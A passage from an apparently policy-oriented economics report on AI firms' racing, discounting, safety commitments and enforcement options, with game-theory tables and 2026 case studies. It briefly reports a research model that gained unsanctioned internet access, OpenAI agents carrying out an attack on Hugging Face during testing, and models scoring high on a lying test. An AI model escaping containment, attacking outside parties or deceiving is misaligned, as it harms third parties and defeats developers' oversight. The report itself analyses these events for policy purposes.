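Patient firms can also be the ones that rush to release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. If a product is unsafe, the disaster happens in the same period as its release, and the firm pays for part of the harm. If a firm releases first and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

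Suppose that a safe product earns $1 billion per period across the whole market, each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and the liability is $4.5 billion. Releasing now loses $100 million on average in the first period. Testing would catch every unsafe product. A safe first mover keeps 70 percent of the market, and there is a 72 percent chance that both products are safe. If the firms don't discount, their expected profits are:

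| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | $440 million | $296 million |
| Firm releases now | $484 million | $390 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both tested.

The first-mover advantage, which comes in the second period, is worth 0.72 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $144 million. Both firms release now if the discount factor is above about 0.69. Between 0.35 and 0.69, there are two equilibria, one where both release and one where both test. Below 0.35, both test. A myopic firm would test first because it counts only the immediate expected loss from an early release.

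Impatience encourages racing in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the danger builds up over time, but it encourages waiting in this one, where the danger is immediate and the reward for rushing comes later. A regulator therefore can't assume that patient developers are safer without knowing when the harm and the extra profit would come.

In the middle range, firms can rush to release early because they fear missing out. A firm has more reason to release early if its rival does, because the two then share the first-period loss. Rushing is also more likely when the two products rely on similar technology, since both are then more likely to be safe and to compete for the same customers later.

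Competition can also cause too much delay. When tests are imprecise and the products are similar, a firm may wait for its rival to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. If both wait, they can earn less than if both had released.

Choi and colleagues find that well-chosen liability can align the firms' joint interests with society's but doesn't stop them from competing to be first. They see this as an argument for direct regulation based on risk assessments.

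### More competitors, and the value of a promise

A race can become more dangerous when it involves more than two firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

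When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains this much as Tan does, saying that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Her explanation was reported by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches.

Unlike Tan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one firm's restraint can spread to its rivals. If a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This gives firms a selfish reason to support regulation. UChicago Harris offers that as one explanation for why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it.

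Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when few firms compete. A cautious public project might help instead by encouraging private firms to slow down.

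### A race experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in the race game described earlier, where unsafe development pays more in every round. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Safe development advanced a player one step, and unsafe development one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

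The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it. A winner that had chosen unsafe development could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this loss was the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Across 338 participants, 58 percent of choices from the second round onwards were unsafe. The share was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would make fewer unsafe choices at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices.

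The payoffs may explain part of this. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose safety earn 59 units each. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, it has a 10 percent chance of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average of about 99 units. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, the risk from that single choice is similar, at about 7 percent.

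The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. After a rival chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so in the next round were about 2.3 times as high. The effect of falling behind was less certain than the title suggests. When both players had chosen safety in the previous round, each extra step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the effect tended in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. None of these patterns was among the predictions registered in advance.

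The copying is consistent with the idea that one firm's restraint can encourage another's. The experiment provides little evidence about patience, because it lasted about 20 minutes. It also can't test Tan's argument about shared disasters, because only the winner could suffer the setback.

### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports the same two-player race with seven language models in place of people. The table covers the first five rounds.

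| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The remaining model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The averages do not show differences in strategy. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people's choices depended mostly on what their rival had just done.

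In races with three to five players, the effect of falling behind varied by model. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, while GPT-5.4-nano made them about 85 percent of the time in any position. The prompt had a much larger effect than position. Among the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

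A model's choices may reflect mistakes about how the race worked. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the race only 22 percent of the time. These results are more useful as a warning about simulated companies than as a forecast of how real companies would behave.

### What a common standard would change

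Suppose a government makes Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold a legal limit. The table applies their payoff formulas to the earlier numbers and three constant hazards. It shows the present value of a firm's profits, in millions of dollars, if neither firm ever reacts to the other and there are no penalties.

| Hazard | Both race | Both comply | Firm violates, rival complies | Firm complies, rival violates |
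|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 435 | 400 | 556 | 303 |
| 0.9 | 345 | 400 | 417 | 256 |
| 1.2 | 313 | 400 | 370 | 238 |

At a hazard of 0.9, a limit that binds both firms raises each one's value by 16 percent, so both have reason to support it. Yet each would gain another 4 percent by breaking the limit while its rival complied. A developer worth $100 billion would gain about $4 billion this way, far more than the maximum EU fine of $600 million in the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion in revenue. A company's support for a standard is therefore weak evidence that it will comply.

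At a hazard of 1.2, each firm prefers to comply as long as its rival does. The government mainly has to convince each firm that the other will comply, and published audits might be enough. At 0.3, both firms would rather race, and a firm that violates while its rival complies gains 39 percent. The public may still want the limit, because the table omits losses to everyone outside the two firms, but the regulator would have to enforce it against the whole industry's wishes.

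A limit that binds only one firm achieves very little in this model. At a hazard of 0.9, it lowers the complying firm's value to $256 million but doesn't reduce the danger, which depends on the most advanced firm. A national standard has the same weakness if a capable developer operates where it doesn't apply.

In Tan's example, a rule that reliably stopped both players would make it possible again for nobody to deploy. A player would then deploy only if the prize were worth more than $62.5 billion, instead of $12.5 billion. The threshold should be $112.5 billion when both players' losses are counted, so the regulator would still need to set a stricter test than a player would choose for itself. In Choi and colleagues' model, compulsory testing raises each firm's expected profit from $390 million to $440 million, but a firm would make $484 million if it alone could skip the test.

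A common standard keeps a firm that complies from losing ground to its rival, but it doesn't make either firm more patient, so both still discount penalties that come late.

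## Near-term revenue and compliance in practice

Companies' reported discount rates come from their investment plans, but managers may treat safety differently when money is tight. Researchers have tested this in other industries by studying periods when a small saving determined whether a company met its earnings forecast. The evidence on AI developers is less systematic, consisting of company accounts and a handful of cases from 2026 in which a safety rule threatened to delay a release or help a rival.

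### Injuries and pollution around earnings forecasts

Stock analysts forecast a company's earnings per share, and investors may react badly to even a small miss. When eBay fell one cent short of forecasts at the end of 2004, its share price dropped 22 percent, according to the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). A manager who expects to fall a cent short can make up the difference by cutting training or having staff work faster.

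In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether more workers get hurt when firms are under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. They matched injury reports from US workplaces between 2002 and 2011 with the parent companies' accounts. The data covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. A firm counted as under pressure if it met its forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. About one worker in 24 had a reported injury in those firms, compared with one in 27 in the others, an increase that Caskey and Ozel put at roughly 12 percent.

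Studies of pollution have found the same pattern. The UCLA Anderson Review describes American research in which companies released 15 percent more toxic chemicals when they just met their forecasts. Zheng Liu and colleagues studied Chinese factories' emissions from 2003 to 2012 and found that those under earnings pressure emitted 26.7 percent more sulphur dioxide per unit of output, according to Smith School of Business' *Profit vs Planet*.

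| Harm | Increase under earnings pressure | Where the increase was smaller or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries, US | About 12% | Unionised industries, states where injuries raise insurance costs more, firms with many government contracts |
| Toxic releases, US | About 15% | Pollutants that regulators monitor in real time |
| Sulphur dioxide per unit of output, China | 26.7% | Areas with stronger monitoring |

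The last column suggests that earnings pressure does less damage when the company soon pays for the harm or a regulator soon notices it. In the compliance condition, those companies have a higher p or a shorter T.

Companies that only just met their earnings forecasts had more injuries than companies that comfortably beat theirs. This fits cost-cutting better than a surge in orders, which could raise both earnings and injuries without any cut in safety, but should then have raised injuries at the companies that comfortably beat their forecasts too. The American pollution data also fit cost-cutting better. In the years of higher pollution, production did not rise unusually, and production costs fell relative to sales. Companies can switch off some of the equipment that removes toxic gases and turn it on again later.

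Companies that narrowly meet their forecasts may have unusually demanding managers, who would cause more injuries in any year, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The Chinese result also may not apply to many other companies, because the increase was concentrated in those owned by the central government, which face weaker enforcement.

American companies with better environmental ratings polluted less overall, but they increased their pollution more than other companies did when they needed to meet a financial forecast. One explanation is that a company with a good record can pollute more before regulators or customers object. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's reputation for caution is weak evidence of how it will act under financial pressure.

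These studies don't measure discounting directly. Caskey and Ozel think managers may lose sight of injuries because the costs are indirect and come later, which is a failure of attention. A manager could also cut safety work without discounting or overlooking future costs. Suppose that missing a forecast would reduce a $50 billion company's market value by 5 percent, or $2.5 billion. Postponing $10 million of safety work would let the company meet the forecast but cause $100 million of costs later. If the fall in the share price would last, postponing the work is profitable even at a discount rate of zero. If the price would recover within weeks, only shareholders who plan to sell soon would benefit.

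Private owners may do better on safety than public shareholders, even when they plan to sell. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that worker safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies. The new owners had no analysts to satisfy, and they expected a future buyer to inspect the company's safety record. Short-term ownership therefore does less harm when the next owner can see what the current one neglected.

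### AI developers' finances in late 2026

Analysts' forecasts now matter to some AI developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the price briefly rose enough to value the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

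Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts to sell those shares. The table uses figures from its amended filing of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
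| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The company attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. The donation charge used no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

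Anthropic wasn't short of money either. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, total about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes much of this money regardless of how much customers use its models, while many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

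A company in this position can survive a bad quarter but not several years of weak growth, so it has a strong reason to avoid any delay that might send customers to a rival. Kahn reports that Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Those contracts also make a delayed release less costly.

Release schedules have become very tight. Gemini 4 Neon, launched on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). A developer can now release a newer model before a month-long safety test of the previous one is finished.

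### What the spending shows about patience

Heavy spending on future models is a sign of patience, because a myopic firm would spend nothing on research that pays off later. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, which was about 60 percent of its revenue and four times what it spent on computing to serve customers.

The size of the commitments is weaker evidence. An impatient company might readily sign a 20-year contract because it gives little weight to the later payments. It might also expect its suppliers to bear part of the loss if it failed. Research spending may pay off within months if the next model sells well, so it shows only that a developer looks ahead a year or two.

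Even a developer that values its long-term profits can neglect harm to other people. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Most of such a loss would fall on people who own no shares in the company, whatever discount rate it uses.

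Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some protection from impatient shareholders, who can't easily replace them. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. On matters put to shareholders generally, the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

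Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to keep staff who own shares. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Whether this governance structure works will be clearer after Anthropic has missed one or two financial forecasts.

### Why short delays are expensive

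Impatience accounts for little of what a developer loses from a short delay. Suppose a safety test postpones $100 million of profit by one month. The delay costs the developer $1.2 million in present value at a discount rate of 15 percent a year, and $4.3 million at 70 percent. But if a rival uses that month to take a tenth of the profit permanently, the developer loses $10 million whatever its discount rate.

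Discounting matters more for a penalty or disaster that might follow years later. But some AI company leaders think a disaster could be close. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Dario Amodei warned in September that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. A loss six months away keeps 93 percent of its weight at an annual discount rate of 15 percent, and 77 percent at a rate of 70 percent. If a developer shares Amodei's view and still releases a risky model, the reason is probably something other than delay, such as a rival's progress or the fact that other people would bear most of the harm.

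### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the company would put matching safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns against such changes, but she also gives the company's reasons.

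Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The original promise was time-inconsistent in the same way as a regulator's threat to block a finished model. It was easy to make while the dangerous capabilities were distant, but became harder to keep as they approached. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate the lost returns.

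Competition explains the change better than discounting does. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that holds back while its rival races loses value without reducing the danger. Even a patient company would abandon a promise with those results. Anthropic's later position fits this account. Mowshowitz interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The same position would suit a company that simply wanted to keep growing, and the two motives will be hard to tell apart until rivals offer to slow down.

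Karnofsky's argument also implies, more generally, that if crossing a threshold automatically triggers a ruinous pause, the people who measure the model have a reason to find that it hasn't crossed. A milder consequence could produce more honest measurements. Anthropic's conduct in November gives this some support. Rijo reports that on 2 November, in an amended filing, the company told investors it might "imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research progress. Eight days later, shortly before it sold its shares, it said in another amended filing that it had met the threshold. However, METR (November 2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the company had understated the acceleration.

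### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks make their promises conditional. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

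Such a clause openly responds to competition and doesn't involve a discount rate. It makes the promise more believable, since the developer never has to fall far behind to keep its safeguards. It could even discourage a rival from relaxing its safeguards first, because the rival would lose any advantage once others followed.

The promise then becomes only as reliable as the least careful competitor. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 10 percent chance of weakening its safeguards in any given year. The chance that none does is 66 percent after one year and 28 percent after three. The developer must still keep stronger safeguards than the rival, but if the rival has almost none, this requires very little.

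A legal standard that applied to every developer would remove the reason for the clause. But where a law only requires companies to follow their own frameworks, a company that used the clause properly could weaken its safeguards and still comply with the law.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous sentence

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that label. According to the Midas Project, the company's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards but also acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

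OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

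California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that departs from its framework may now be breaking the law, not just its own policy. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to do much to deter a release, even if the developer had to pay it immediately.

Unclear wording is the most direct explanation for this case. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, though revenue may still have affected which reading it chose. If a company nearly always resolves unclear rules in favour of release, near-term revenue or competition is a better explanation than the wording, which alone would lead it to choose caution about as often.

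Gallagher describes two more cases in which the company chose to release. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves a model. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later it published a safety document for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Midas Project believes had been running the updated mode since the update. A one-week delay changes the present value of a cost by only half a percent, even at a yearly discount rate of 30 percent, so discounting can't explain the gap. A rush to release before a rival, or a disagreement about what counts as a new model, is a more plausible explanation.

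In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. One of its later models scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. He's simulation would give a regulator reason to look for results like this, but a single score is weak evidence that xAI aimed for that score.

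These cases show a weakness in requiring developers to follow their own rules. A breach is easier to prove when the promise is precise, so the law gives developers a reason to write vague promises. The cases can't show how often developers break their frameworks, because the Midas Project looks for failures and has no reason to publicise the times a company quietly delayed a model.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Midas Project calls the framework much thinner than that policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find the company in compliance.

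### Drifting out of compliance

The explanations so far assume that someone weighed the trade-offs and made a choice. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that organisations can also gradually become unsafe without anyone choosing it. People make a small exception to a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the exception becomes normal practice.

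The main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had recorded seal damage on earlier flights, but managers came to treat it as acceptable because those flights had returned safely. As the schedule slipped, the burden of proof also shifted to engineers who wanted to delay the launch, and they had to prove that it was unsafe.

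Barkett and colleagues' account resembles the earlier example of a developer that learned from a lucky rival, but it puts more weight on how a company is organised. Safety staff may discover a problem but lack the authority to stop a release, and their findings may never reach the people who have that authority. Regulators can also drift towards weaker oversight. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's own employees carried out much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

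If drift explains a violation, a larger or faster fine may do little, because managers don't believe they are violating anything. Barkett and colleagues instead recommend safety teams with the power to stop a deployment, written answers to staff objections, and outside investigators who publish their findings in full.

The evidence for drift at AI companies still comes mostly from analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Drift is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its pause, because the company made that decision openly and defended it. It is a more plausible explanation for decisions like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where staff could come to believe that a requirement had never applied.

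### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work twice in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

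OpenAI paused for 11 days even though this gave rivals time to catch up or move further ahead, so competition evidently doesn't prevent all unilateral restraint. After the pause, OpenAI also began training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These measures will keep causing delays after the public has forgotten the pause.

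Still, the pauses don't require much patience. The danger was immediate, since a model had already got past a barrier. The September pause also came while California was investigating the company over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during the pauses. A training pause mostly reduces later revenue by delaying the next model, so a company that heavily discounts future revenue would find it cheaper than a pause in sales.

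A longer pause would reveal more about a company's patience. Stopping for two weeks after an embarrassing accident would take little patience, but a company that stopped for six months because of a danger it only expected would give up far more.

### Models held back from release

Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than those they sell. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release the strongest models safely. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

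A company that cared only about this quarter's revenue would be more likely to release such a model. Waiting is therefore evidence against myopia, although safety may not be the only reason for it. Anthropic was already paying extra for computing power at short notice, and it may lack the capacity to offer a larger model to every customer. A developer can also use the model to speed up its own research, which gives it an advantage that rivals can't see.

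Disagreement about risk probably matters more here than in the other cases. Axios reported that some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others think training should stop. Two equally patient people could reach those conclusions if one gave the model a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other gave it 20 percent. A larger fine wouldn't narrow the disagreement, but publishing the test results might.

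### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They said that safety should come before growth, even at a cost. Dario Amodei called for the slowdown first, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

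A joint call is what one would expect if competition is the main obstacle. Each company might slow down if the others did, and can use a public statement to tell them it is willing. A joint call would make little sense if the main obstacle were impatience, because each company could decide on its own how much weight to give the future. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that, ten days before the joint call, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had argued for coordinating the pace of development to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom".

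The companies had other reasons to speak. Governments were examining recent hacking incidents, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Google DeepMind and Anthropic also wanted industry to lead in writing the standards, which would give them influence over the requirements they would have to meet.

AI companies give up nothing by talking about slowing down, and their record since September is mixed. OpenAI's second pause began eight days after the calls, but an accident prompted it. Google released four models in the seven weeks to mid-November. Longer gaps between training runs, or a limit on computing power that outsiders could check, would be better evidence that the companies meant to slow down together. The government had not pushed them to do so. President Trump dismissed the concerns as exaggerated and blamed "very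 negative forces".

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the calls, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* On 3 December, the White House set dates for carrying out the accord, Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

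| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |

Because the commitments are voluntary, a company doesn't break the law by missing a date, though it would risk bad publicity and the government's displeasure. If it falsely told the public that it had complied, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive.

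The government is also a customer, which could give it more influence than the accord itself. In Caskey and Ozel's data, earnings pressure raised injuries less at firms with many government contracts, since an agency may refuse a bidder with a poor safety record. But officials can also use this influence against a safeguard. Nolan reports that in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept the restriction and lost federal business, which suggests that it does not always put near-term revenue first.

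The December deadline is an easy test of whether companies that discount the future will comply. Hiring an auditor costs very little compared with these companies' revenue, and the deadline is so close that even a company discounting at 70 percent a year would give it about 96 percent of its full weight. If a company misses it, unclear requirements would be a more plausible explanation than heavy discounting, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. The EU had the same problem when it set dates for its high-risk duties before the technical standards existed.

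The accord will face a harder test when an auditor finds a fault in a model that is ready for release. The company would have to decide whether to delay the release and lose weeks of sales, and its rivals would have to decide whether to wait. The outcome will depend partly on whether the auditor can publish the finding, since customers and competitors cannot respond to a report that only the company sees.

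## Enforcement that works on short-sighted firms

A fine that comes years after a violation has little effect on a firm that discounts heavily and none on a myopic one. A regulator can instead use measures that take sales, money or computing power from the firm sooner, or reward it sooner for being careful. The table starts with the losses that a firm can't put off and ends with rewards.

| Measure | When the firm bears the cost | Must the firm look ahead? | What the regulator needs | Where it fails |
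|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | At once, in lost sales | No | Willingness to refuse a finished product | Harm before release, or from models nobody can recall |
| Required safety spending | During development | No | Foresight to require it before the danger appears | Firms relabel other research as safety work |
| Insurance priced by risk | Every year, in the premium | No | Little patience, but the insurer needs a lot | Losses too large or too new to price |
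| Bond | Deposit at once, forfeit later | Yes, to value the refund | Willingness to keep the money | Very impatient firms |
| Escalating penalties | After repeated violations | Yes | Steady enforcement for years | The first violation is already a disaster |
| Deferred executive pay | Years later | Yes, the executive must | Investigators who finish before the pay is due | Executives with much more to gain elsewhere |
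| Rewards for safety | The reward comes within about a year | No | A budget that lasts | Firms collect for work they would do anyway |

### Approval before release

Requiring developers to pass safety tests before release removes the profit from skipping a test to sell sooner, as long as the regulator can block sales. Even short-sighted developers respond, because they would lose sales immediately.

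Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) why approval can work better than charging developers for the harm they cause. In their model, a developer can release a product to some or all of the public in one period, then decide whether to sell it in the next. The product may harm people who don't use it. If the developer and society agree on how likely the harm is, a charge equal to the actual damage leads the developer to choose what is best for society. The charge fails if the developer is more optimistic than society, which Guerreiro and colleagues consider the natural assumption.

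Suppose a product is worth $100 to each user, and the developer charges that much. The regulator estimates a 20 percent chance that each user's copy does $1,000 of harm to other people, while the developer puts the chance at 2 percent. By the regulator's estimate, each sale costs society a net $100. The developer expects to pay only $20 per user in damages, so it releases the product to everyone. Delaying the damages has the same effect. A developer that shared the regulator's estimate but discounted at 15 percent a year would value $200 in expected damages due in five years at $99, so it would release the product too.

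The government could instead collect the expected $200 at the time of sale. That solves the problem of delay, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a trial, because it is confident the trial will lead to a profitable release. In principle, the government could adjust the charge for the developer's beliefs. But it can't observe those beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less.

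Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage process. The regulator first caps the number of people who can use the product in a trial. It then looks at the results and either approves general release or makes the developer withdraw the product. Neither stage requires the regulator to know what the developer believes.

The next table applies their model to 100 million potential users, weighting the two periods equally. It assumes that a trial's chance of revealing the truth is the square root of the share of users who take part.

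| Policy | People who use the product at first | Chance of learning the truth | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for actual damage | 100 million | 100% | −$2.0 billion |
| Charge for expected damage at sale | 24 million | 49% | $1.5 billion |
| Capped trial, then a decision | 16 million | 40% | $1.6 billion |

Most of the benefit in this example comes from preventing a full release at the start, and the exact size of the trial matters much less. But the charge at sale works only if the developer can pay it. If limited liability means the developer never pays more than its sales revenue, it loses nothing by selling to everyone at once, and society again loses $2 billion. A cap on users avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's assets.

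The regulator in this model doesn't have to commit in advance, because it makes the best decision once the trial results are in. That depends on treating the product as fixed. In an earlier version, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) also let the developer choose how innovative the product would be, and found that testing and approval no longer guaranteed an efficient result. The waiver problem recurs here because the developer chooses its design before the regulator decides.

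The cap sets only a maximum number of places in the trial. A myopic developer will fill them all if each sale is profitable today, but it won't run a trial that loses money, because it gives no weight to what it would learn. The regulator would have to pay for such a trial or keep the product off the market.

Financial regulators already use limited trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 other financial regulators have followed, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. Pilot schemes for self-driving cars work in a similar way.

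AI fits the model less well in three respects. In the model, a developer can reverse the first release, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the files needed to run it. A trial with ordinary users is also a poor test of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, so the first stage would have to rely on experts who attack the AI model under controlled conditions. And a review at public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. A review before staff can use a new AI model, like the one OpenAI has since introduced, would come earlier.

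### Safety spending during development

A regulator can also act well before release by requiring a developer to put part of its computing power into safety research. The regulator can check compliance every month, so it doesn't matter whether the developer values the later benefit.

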